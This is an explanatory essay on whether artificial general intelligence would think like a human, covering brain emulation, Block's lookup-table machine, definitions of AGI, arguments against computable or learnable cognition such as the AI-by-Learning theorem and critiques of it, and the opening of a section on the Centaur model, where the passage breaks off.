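# Would Artificial General Intelligence Think Like a Human? Imitation, Brain Emulation and Capability

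## What it means for a machine to copy human thinking

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, whether any present system meets it, and how an AGI would think. It might reproduce human thought in detail, including its mistakes, or get similar results by methods no person uses. This matters for capability because a faithful copy of a person would have that person's limits as well as their talents, while a looser approximation could be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

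Engineers have two ways to build a machine that resembles a person. They can train a system on records of what people say and do, which is how companies build language models, the neural networks behind widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Or they can try to rebuild a brain in software, neuron by neuron, which researchers call whole brain emulation. Brain emulation is still a research project, and its working models are mostly of worms, flies and fish larvae.

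### Outputs, steps and causes

The phrase "thinks like a human" can describe three degrees of similarity. In a behavioural match, the machine gives the outputs a person would give, including the errors. In a process match, it reaches its outputs through the same intermediate steps as the person. A machine could also share the underlying causes, with a model of the person's neurons producing the steps and outputs as the brain does. Investigators can compare outputs directly, but they have to infer the steps and measure a brain to check the causes.

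Cognitive scientists use a similar scheme, the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes the computational level as the abstract problem that a system solves and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level as the processes and representations that approximate this solution, and the implementation level as their physical form. An earlier version by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels because it separated the choice of mechanisms from the hardware.

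*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for judging whether AI systems are conscious, matches behaviour to Marr's computational level and information processing to his algorithmic level. It divides implementation into the system's own causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. This division is useful for thinking about brain emulation because a software brain might reproduce the wiring but leave out the hormones or the body.

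Outputs correspond only loosely to Marr's computational level, though, because a description at that level states the ideal solution, which people often miss. A calculator and a schoolchild solve the same problem when they multiply, but the calculator does not make the child's mistakes, so it does not match the child's behaviour. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), artificial neural networks also blur the line between the two lower levels, algorithm and implementation. Whether a network takes "the same steps" as a person therefore depends partly on which description of its activity an investigator picks.

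### Multiplying 17 by 24

Suppose a calculator, a program that follows one person's mental shortcut, and an emulation of that person's brain each multiply 17 by 24. All three normally answer 408.

| System | Route to 408 | A likely wrong answer | What changes the response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator working in binary | 24 × 16 = 384, plus 24 | None in normal use; 409 if one bit is faulty | Almost nothing |
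| Shortcut program | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 | 388, if the program allows for slips | The number of steps |
| Brain emulation | Whatever the person would do that day | 388, or another of the person's usual slips | The number of steps, tiredness, distraction, perhaps practice |

The wrong answer 388 for 17 × 24 comes from working out 4 × 7 = 28, writing down the 8 and forgetting to carry the 2, so that 17 × 4 comes out as 48 and the total as 340 + 48. Someone who rounds up instead, and subtracts 17 from 17 × 25 = 425, would make different mistakes, such as stopping at 425. Hardly anyone would answer 409, because 7 × 4 ends in 8 and so must the answer. With enough wrong answers, we could distinguish the calculator from the person and see which shortcut the person uses.

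Response times help too. The calculator takes almost the same time on 20 × 24 as on 17 × 24, while the shortcut program and the emulated person both finish 20 × 24 sooner. How many seconds an emulation takes depends on the computer it runs on, so a fair comparison uses the ratio of times on different problems, or the time that passes within the simulation.

Telling the shortcut program from the emulation is harder. A programmer could add a small chance of a lost carry and a delay for each step, and the program would then match the person's errors and timing on ordinary sums. But the program and the emulation would behave differently under conditions the programmer did not plan for. If the emulation includes hearing and somebody reads out a telephone number during the sum, the emulated person may lose track of it, while the program continues as before.

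### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and initial conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. By these definitions, the shortcut program is a simulation even though it follows the person's steps, because nothing in it corresponds to neurons.

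They give the example of a language model that learns from one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the state of the writer's brain. This is a strong argument about copying one person from one diary, but it applies less to a model that learns from millions of writers, which might come to resemble people in general without matching any of them.

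In the online edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues give five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation":

- It covers approximately all the neurons.
- It respects an accurate connectome, which is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.
- It models the diversity of cell types.
- It uses at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold.
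- It operates at the timescale on which neurons fire.

The two editions define a whole brain differently. The report requires at least 90% of the neurons, while the online edition requires at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. An emulation can meet the conditions without being faithful, which Zanichelli and colleagues measure separately by how closely a model's predictions match measurements of the real brain. The five conditions also don't include plasticity, the changes in connections that underlie learning, so a minimal emulation might not get faster at multiplying 17 by 24 with practice.

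### Matching answers by looking them up

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could match a person's outputs completely without sharing any of the process behind them. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because there is a limit to what anyone can type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second line. When the judge answers, the machine narrows the search to conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The programmers might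 write every reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would have given it. The machine would then talk like her, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers supplied all the intelligence in its replies.

The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation of about 100 such sentences gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means.

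The computer scientist Stuart Shieber disagrees in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), defending the Turing test by arguing that no memorizing machine could pass it. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's reasoning, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. For machines that people could build, Shieber's point is stronger than Block's reply to the size objection, because a system that copes with an open-ended range of new questions cannot be relying on a complete table of answers.

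A machine that does not use a lookup table could still produce humanlike behaviour through many different processes. Block describes Martians who behave just as humans do, trade with them and write for their journals, but whose psychology turns out to work quite differently. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. So a machine that behaves like a human may not think like one, and that difference would not be evidence of low ability.

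### Programs that follow people thinking aloud

Process match became a research aim in the 1950s, when Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote programs that proved theorems in logic and played chess. They wanted to know how people solve such problems, as well as whether a computer could. Newell and Simon recorded a volunteer thinking aloud while working on a problem. They then built a program from elementary operations, such as comparing two expressions or trying a rule, ran it on the same problem and compared the printed trace of its steps with the transcript. They revised the program wherever the two differed.

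The General Problem Solver compared the logical expression it had with the one it needed, found a difference between them, and searched for a rule that would reduce it. If the rule did not apply, making it apply became a new subgoal. Students working on the same exercises often talked through them in much the same way.

Comparing a program's steps with a person's is a stricter test than comparing their answers. Two programs may both prove a theorem, but only one may try the same dead end as a student at the same point in the proof. However, a transcript of a person's reasoning is incomplete because people leave out steps they do not notice taking. A researcher who revises a program to match one transcript may also be fitting details peculiar to that session. Despite these problems, comparing programs with transcripts was the dominant approach to studying human problem solving until the mid-1990s.

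### General intelligence and human-level intelligence

Research on AGI has mostly had a different aim, and its definitions require less resemblance to humans. Two of them apply regardless of the method a system uses. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues, which rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do.

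In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) start from human psychology instead. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on ability tests. The score has ten parts, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results are mainly useful for showing how uneven a model's abilities can be.

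It is debatable how to combine uneven scores across domains into a single score. With a plain average, strength in mathematics makes up for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and varies how heavily a weak domain counts. Under a geometric mean, a zero in any domain makes the whole score zero, and GPT-5 scored zero in one domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also does not state whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

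Even this definition does not require a system to behave like a human. Its speed component includes fast, accurate arithmetic, so a system gains marks by avoiding the mistake of a person who says 388. The human profile determines which abilities count, but no marks depend on making human errors or following human steps.

Yampolskiy distinguishes human-level AI from AGI more sharply. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which can neither multiply 317 by 913 nor memorize a phone number, and explains that most people can't either. He considers an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and he lists tasks that seem to be beyond people, such as telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes, which software can do. He also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines cutting the optic nerve and reconnecting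 its million fibres in a fixed random order. LeCun is sure that a human brain, even an infant's, would never learn to see as well through the scrambled nerve. Yampolskiy concludes that humans are not general intelligences, that human-level AI is at most a subset of AGI, and that AGI is the same thing as superintelligence.

That conclusion depends mostly on the definition of AGI. If AGI only has to do most intellectual work as well as people do, a human-level system qualifies without being superintelligent. LeCun, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that because human abilities are narrow, no general intelligence exists. Neither objection undermines the phone-number case. A system that perfectly matched an ordinary person's behaviour would also fail where that person does. Making a system more humanlike can therefore make it less capable, so a developer who wants a capable system has reason to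 give up some of the likeness.

### How language models learn from people

Both pressures act on a language model during training. A model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first and longest stage of training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). If the model gave the actual next word probability p, the penalty is −log p, which linguists call surprisal. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a word with probability 1/2 and 2 bits for a word with probability 1/4. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average penalty.

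This penalty is lowest when a model matches what people write, including their errors. If 95% of the people who write "17 × 24 =" go on to write 408 and 5% write 388, a model that gives those answers probabilities of 95% and 5% has an average penalty of about 0.29 bits. A model that puts 99.9% on the correct answer and 0.1% on 388 has a higher average penalty, about 0.50 bits, because it would give the correct answer more often than people do.

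Later stages of training change the target. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a score for each one steers the next adjustment. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check. If the check gives one point for 408 and none for anything else, the best policy is to answer 408 every time, no matter how many people would get it wrong.

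Many models also write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. For 17 × 24, it might contain the partial products 340 and 68, as a student's commentary would. But when developers score only the final answer, training favours whatever intermediate text leads to correct answers, including text that no student would write. It is also hard to tell from the parameters what the model is doing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that automatic tuning on this scale makes it hard to work out the procedure behind a network's decisions.

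Training a model on human records constrains its outputs but not the internal steps that produce them. Builders of a brain emulation instead try to copy the causes of human thinking. If they copy enough of these causes, the steps and outputs should follow without anyone specifying them.

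## Arguments that human thinking cannot be computed or learned from data

Both routes to a humanlike machine assume that a computer can carry out human thinking. Learning from people's words and actions also assumes that a training procedure can find the right program from examples in a reasonable time. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued against both assumptions.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the arguments by the kind of limit they involve. Some critics hold that no computer could produce what people produce. Others accept that a computer could in principle, but think that it would take impossibly long, or that no training procedure could find the program from a feasible amount of data. Some think that language models cannot represent the necessary computation, and others deny that thinking is computation at all.

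Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, finds that a surprising number of these arguments are about what a system can learn. LeCun, for example, argues that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how the world behaves. A large enough network could represent one, so the dispute is about whether training on text produces it.

### Gödel's theorem

The most ambitious claim is that no computer could match human thinking, however long it ran. Its best-known defenders are the philosopher John Lucas, who published his version in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued for it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

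Some arguments that human thinking cannot be computed start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules of proof that a machine could check. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "G cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

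Suppose someone claims that a program reproduces everything a mathematician can prove. The program's theorems make up a formal system, which has its own sentence G that the program cannot prove. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Lucas and Penrose conclude that no program is equivalent to the mathematician, because the same reasoning works against each one. Penrose doesn't conclude that the mind is beyond science. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, but not a kind that an ordinary computer can perform.

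The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the program can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent, and this system is supposed to be a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the mathematician is such a system, the mathematician cannot prove it either, and claiming that mathematicians know their own consistency in some other way assumes that they are not machines.

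There is also little reason to think that people are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out that it contained a contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle. But that makes it an argument about an ideal mathematician who corrects every error, and a machine that copied a real mathematician would copy the errors too. Gödel's theorem limits only what a consistent system can prove, so it does not prevent a fallible program from asserting G.

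Even if the argument worked, it would matter little for most intellectual work. The sentences a program could not prove would be specially constructed ones about its own proofs, and failing to prove them would not stop it from designing a bridge or diagnosing an illness.

### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate an argument from their earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, and that a computer could simulate a brain if someone supplied the right equations and the starting conditions. They deny that anyone can obtain these. Their argument has four steps:

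1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
4. So no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that a complex system generates.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, evolves, depends on its context, stays away from equilibrium and has no stable set of possible states. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, and engineers can write down equations for it.

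The argument's central mathematical concept is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The two factors average 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time loses 10% of their wealth every two rounds, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the crowd's expected wealth is about 130 times what it started with, while a typical player has about 0.5% of their starting wealth left.

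Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so past examples are not a fair sample of the future. Machine learning relies on training data that come from the same distribution as the data a system receives in use. If the distributions differ, low training error does not guarantee good performance in use.

However, a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to learn. For example, a factory might make equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If somebody picks one coin at random and tosses it forever, the long-run share of heads will be either 90% or 10%, while the average across all coins is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. A system that has learned from many such coins can still predict well after a few tosses. After four heads and one tail, the odds are 729 to 1 that the coin favours heads.

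Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this kind of objection and warn that simple examples contain recurrent patterns that real complex systems lack. Their argument therefore depends on the premise that human behaviour lacks such patterns, which is an empirical claim and does not follow from non-ergodicity. They concede that some patterns exist when they describe language models as computable partial models that get syntax mostly right. Experiments are needed to determine how much of human behaviour has learnable patterns.

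The argument also seems to apply to people, who live in the same changing world as machines and can learn only from the past. If a changing environment made it impossible to learn general skills from experience, people would not have them either. People may cope because they keep learning, which many present models do not do once training ends, but the argument does not show that a machine cannot keep learning.

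Supporters of brain emulation can give a different reply, citing a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including the brain. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the principle is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require specifying the quantum state of roughly 10^26 particles and the environment they interact with. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events, so it could not forecast an open environment.

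The point about measurement is a good argument against simulating every particle. Researchers who work on brain emulation hope that a description of neurons and their connections will be enough, but neuroscience has not settled whether it will be. The point about forecasting is weaker. A person's brain also follows a single course of events and forecasts the world badly, so a copy would only have to cope as well as the original does.

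Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss the rising test scores of language models. They cite OpenAI's audit, announced in February 2026, of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software. The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the published solutions, probably because the models had seen them in training. Prior exposure makes scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct repairs, which makes scores too low. These problems make a model's ability uncertain, but they do not show that the ability is impossible.

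### The AI-by-Learning theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that human cognition is computation, but they claim to prove that learning from human behaviour cannot feasibly produce a humanlike system.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, whose task is much easier than a real engineer's. She can collect examples free of error and bias, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a program meeting her goal exists. The researchers reason that if the task is infeasible even for her, it must be infeasible for real companies with their messy data.

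The formal version of her task, which they name AI-by-Learning, starts with a distribution D of human behaviour in different situations, a way of sampling from it, and a maximum program length K. The engineer must find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random from D, and n is the number of bits needed to describe it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might display in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be humanlike. δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, as long as they do not shrink faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

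This standard is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might display 10 of them. Random choice gives a humanlike behaviour 1% of the time. If situations take 100 bits to describe and ε(n) is 1/n², the algorithm only needs to choose a humanlike behaviour 1.01% of the time, and the engineer's method only needs to find such an algorithm occasionally.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable. The resources required grow far too quickly as situations become more complex. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Checking every string of n bits takes 2^n steps, which is not polynomial. For n = 300, that is about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

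#### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof makes use of an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to people. The solver can sample strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and receives a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most k gives the right label every time.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

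The solver has to say which case it is. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the margin above one half is 1/2^100, so in the second case no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The two cases can still be hard to tell apart, because labels that follow a simple rule can look random to anyone who does not know the rule, as an encrypted message does. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara for the result that the puzzle is intractable.

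#### From the puzzle to the theorem

They then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve the puzzle:

1. Assume that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of the puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, so that there are two possible behaviours and chance is 1/2. Set the maximum program length K equal to k.
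3. Run M on samples from the puzzle. It returns some algorithm A.
4. Draw new samples and count how often A gives the right label.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times, though only a polynomial number, and keep the algorithm with the best score.
6. If the best algorithm clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run of M has probability at least δ(n) of finding one that beats chance. Repeating the runs makes finding one almost certain. If each run succeeds only 1% of the time, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. In the chance case, no such program exists, so M cannot return one, and the test on new samples will almost always show that. The procedure therefore solves the puzzle quickly and with high probability. Because the puzzle is intractable, M cannot exist.

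The proof depends on an assumption that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, that the hardest problems in a class known as NP have no polynomial-time solution. The usual shorthand for this is P ≠ NP. (Because the procedure uses random samples, it needs a slightly stronger version.)

Van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions from the theorem. They write that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They expect rigorous tests to expose the difference every time. They also argue that building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because if engineers could efficiently build the parts and join them together, they could also efficiently build the whole.

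The claim that existing systems fail the theorem's own standard is hard to believe. There are about 2 × 10^28 strings of twenty letters, and almost none of them is a sensible reply to a question. A system that gave a plausible human reply to even one question in a thousand would do far better than chance, and chatbots greatly exceed that rate on ordinary questions. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that the theorem describes what happens as situations grow more complex without limit, but then it cannot be used to predict how well a system will do on situations of any particular size, including those people deal with.

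### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof has a more basic problem. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his critique in 2026.

The problem is in the second step of the reduction. AI-by-Learning begins as the task of learning from human behaviour, so M only has to work on samples of that behaviour. But the reduction gives M samples from the puzzle, which might be the output of a cipher. M could work well on human data and fail on these samples, in which case it would not help solve the puzzle. The reduction works only if M can learn from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The appendix to the theorem does require M to succeed "regardless of the distribution". So the theorem shows that no efficient method can learn every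 pattern that an efficient program could compute, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that nothing in the proof depends on D being about people. If D were instead the photographs and labels in ImageNet, a large image collection, the same steps would "prove" that no feasible method can learn to classify them, yet neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is a trivial task.

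He compares the mistake to a confusion about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. SAT is intractable in general if P ≠ NP, but a computer can solve it quickly when every clause of the formula contains at most two variables. The difficulty of SAT in general therefore doesn't show that a particular formula is hard, which requires examining the formula itself. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar.

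This also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's. Van Rooij and colleagues gave her perfect data, but they also required her method to work on every distribution, which a real engineer's method doesn't have to do.

A repaired proof would have to connect a known hard problem to human behaviour. Guerzhoy says this would first require a precise mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour, which nobody has. Learning methods also have inductive biases, meaning they prefer some patterns over others, and the proof would have to rule out every bias that might suit human data. A method with the right bias might succeed even if a blind search through all possible programs is hopeless. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images.

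One possible repair is to look for a hard problem inside human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, including ciphers, and a learner cannot predict the output of a good cipher without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that this works. People can't carry out long algorithms in their heads, so they write down the intermediate steps, and the task becomes easier if the data includes those steps. If the data leaves out the steps and the key, the task is impossible for people too, for a reason that has nothing to do with intelligence.

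Van Rooij and colleagues have pointed out that the theorem restricts its distributions to those a computer can sample from in polynomial time. Guerzhoy replies in his critique that this restriction still admits countless distributions that resemble no human behaviour. It therefore rules out too little to save the proof. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

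Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a news article about the paper, van Rooij cites their earlier research and says companies will not "even be able to get close" to human-level cognition by training AI systems, whatever resources they use. The 2024 theorem does not support a statement that strong. Their practical advice that psychologists should not replace human volunteers with AI systems could still be sound, because it depends on how closely the systems match people in the experiments concerned.

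### How people came to exist

Guerzhoy also argues against the claim that producing human-level language is intractable. Physical processes on Earth produced people, who use language at that level. If the task is intractable for every physical process, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. A selection effect might explain such an event, because only planets where it happened have observers. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

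The choice is less stark than he makes it. Evolution kept whatever survived and reproduced, without having to match a target, and an animal that talks was one of many possible results. Finding some intelligent organism may be far easier than finding a program that fits a given record of behaviour, so someone could accept that the second problem is intractable without having to explain a miracle. Evolution also had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms. Intractability concerns how the computation required grows as a problem gets larger, and a search can require a huge amount of computation without being impossible for a brain of one particular size. Even if P equalled NP, that alone would not explain how natural selection came to use one of the fast methods.

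So the argument does not refute the claim that learning from behavioural data is intractable. It is stronger against the broader claim that no feasible process could produce a mind, which is the claim needed to rule out AGI altogether.

Children are a more direct counterexample. By listening to and watching other people, a child learns to behave like them within a few years and from a limited amount of data. A child's brain starts with a great deal of evolved structure, but Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including simulating an infant and raising it on her examples. If cognition is computation and a computer can run it efficiently, as van Rooij and colleagues allow, this method should beat chance at humanlike behaviour. She might never discover how to build the infant, but an efficient method would still exist, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. The example fits Guerzhoy's diagnosis,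 since an infant can learn from people but could not learn from arbitrary ciphers.

### Working out the process from the behaviour

Even if an engineer built a system that behaved just as people do, two obstacles would make it hard to infer the mental steps behind that behaviour, whether from watching the system or from watching people.

Different processes can produce identical behaviour, as when a calculator and a person both answer 408 to 17 × 24. Van Rooij and colleagues add that brains, computers or even systems of water pipes could sort a list by the same procedure, so behaviour does not reveal the physical mechanism either. Guest notes in the Radboud University article that people used tables to predict the tides long before they knew what caused them. A model may likewise predict what people will do without explaining how they do it.

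The other obstacle is the time it takes to find even one explanation that fits. In *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021), Patricia Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, imagine a scientist called Dr. Conjectura. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in cognitive science* (2025) describes her task. She has data on a system's behaviour and some knowledge of its inner workings, and she must find a function or an algorithm that is consistent with the data and her background assumptions and can be described within a given length. Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is also intractable, so there is no efficient general method for turning observations into theories of how a mind works, and collecting more observations would not provide one.

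Here again, a result about all possible cases does not settle any particular case. Newell and Simon had no general recipe, but by guessing and revising they found programs whose steps followed their volunteers' reasoning. Brain recordings and response times can also narrow the search. The result does undermine the idea that a behavioural match, together with enough data, will automatically lead to a process match. It has little to do with capability, because engineers regularly build systems without knowing how they work.

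### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and hands back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer following the same rules would do.

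The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. He also considers a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thinks it would not understand Chinese either, because it would reproduce the formal pattern of the firings without the brain's power to cause mental states. On his view, even a perfect brain emulation might lack understanding.

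Searle's argument does not limit what a machine can do. He assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, much as Block assumes that his machine can hold a sensible conversation by looking up its replies in a table. The thought experiment depends on the room's answers being good. Someone fully persuaded by Searle could still expect a computer to pass every exam, write good novels and run a company, and would deny only that it understood what it was doing.

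An argument about understanding is easy to confuse with a prediction about performance when the two appear together. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They also predicted that neither GPT-2, an early language model, nor any other model trained only on text could complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Guerzhoy treats these as separate arguments, and suggests that GPT-3's success later that year refuted the prediction. It did not refute the argument about meaning, because answering "eight" does not by itself prove understanding. But that argument is not a reliable guide to which tasks a system will fail.

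### Human likeness and competence

Even if someone repaired the AI-by-Learning theorem and proved that no feasible method could learn to behave as people do, the result would limit only imitation. The algorithm in the theorem succeeds when its behaviour belongs to B_s, the set of things a person might do in a given situation, so finding a proof that no person would ever think of would count as a failure. A system could still be highly competent by solving problems in its own way.

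Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" cognition without separating the two, because they regard the ability to bring any knowledge to bear on any new problem as the central feature of human thought, and think that a system without it would not be at human level. But a system could have that ability and still make different mistakes from people, use different steps and write in a different style. A proof that general competence is unattainable would have to replace B_s with the set of *good* responses to each situation and show that no feasible method could learn to produce them. It would have to cover methods that use reinforcement learning instead of records of people, which is how some programs learned to excel at games without playing like humans.

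Landgrebe and Smith argue directly against machine competence, claiming that no machine will cope with an open and changing world. But their argument depends on how much of that world has patterns a machine can learn, which we can find out only from experience with actual systems. Evidence of how closely models resemble humans comes from giving models and people the same questions and comparing their responses.

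## Experiments comparing models' choices and answers with people's

The largest comparison so far used Centaur, a language model trained to predict what volunteers do in psychology experiments. Its developers, led by the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz, claim in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". *Nature* published the paper in July 2025, and within months several groups had found tests on which Centaur does not behave like a person.

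### How Centaur learned

Binz and colleagues built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 published experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote every experiment in plain English by hand, so that one volunteer's whole session became a single text. A typical text describes two slot machines, B and C, and then lists which machine the volunteer chose on each turn and how many points it gave. In other experiments people chose between gambles, remembered letters, or learned to forecast the weather from tarot cards.

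The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Where a layer of the network normally multiplies its input X by a large matrix W, it now outputs XW + αXL₁L₂. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows, and the number α sets the size of the correction. Training adjusts only L₁ and L₂. The penalty was the usual surprisal, but it applied only to the words that recorded a volunteer's choice, so the model was trained to predict choices and not the experimenters' instructions.

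### How well it predicts

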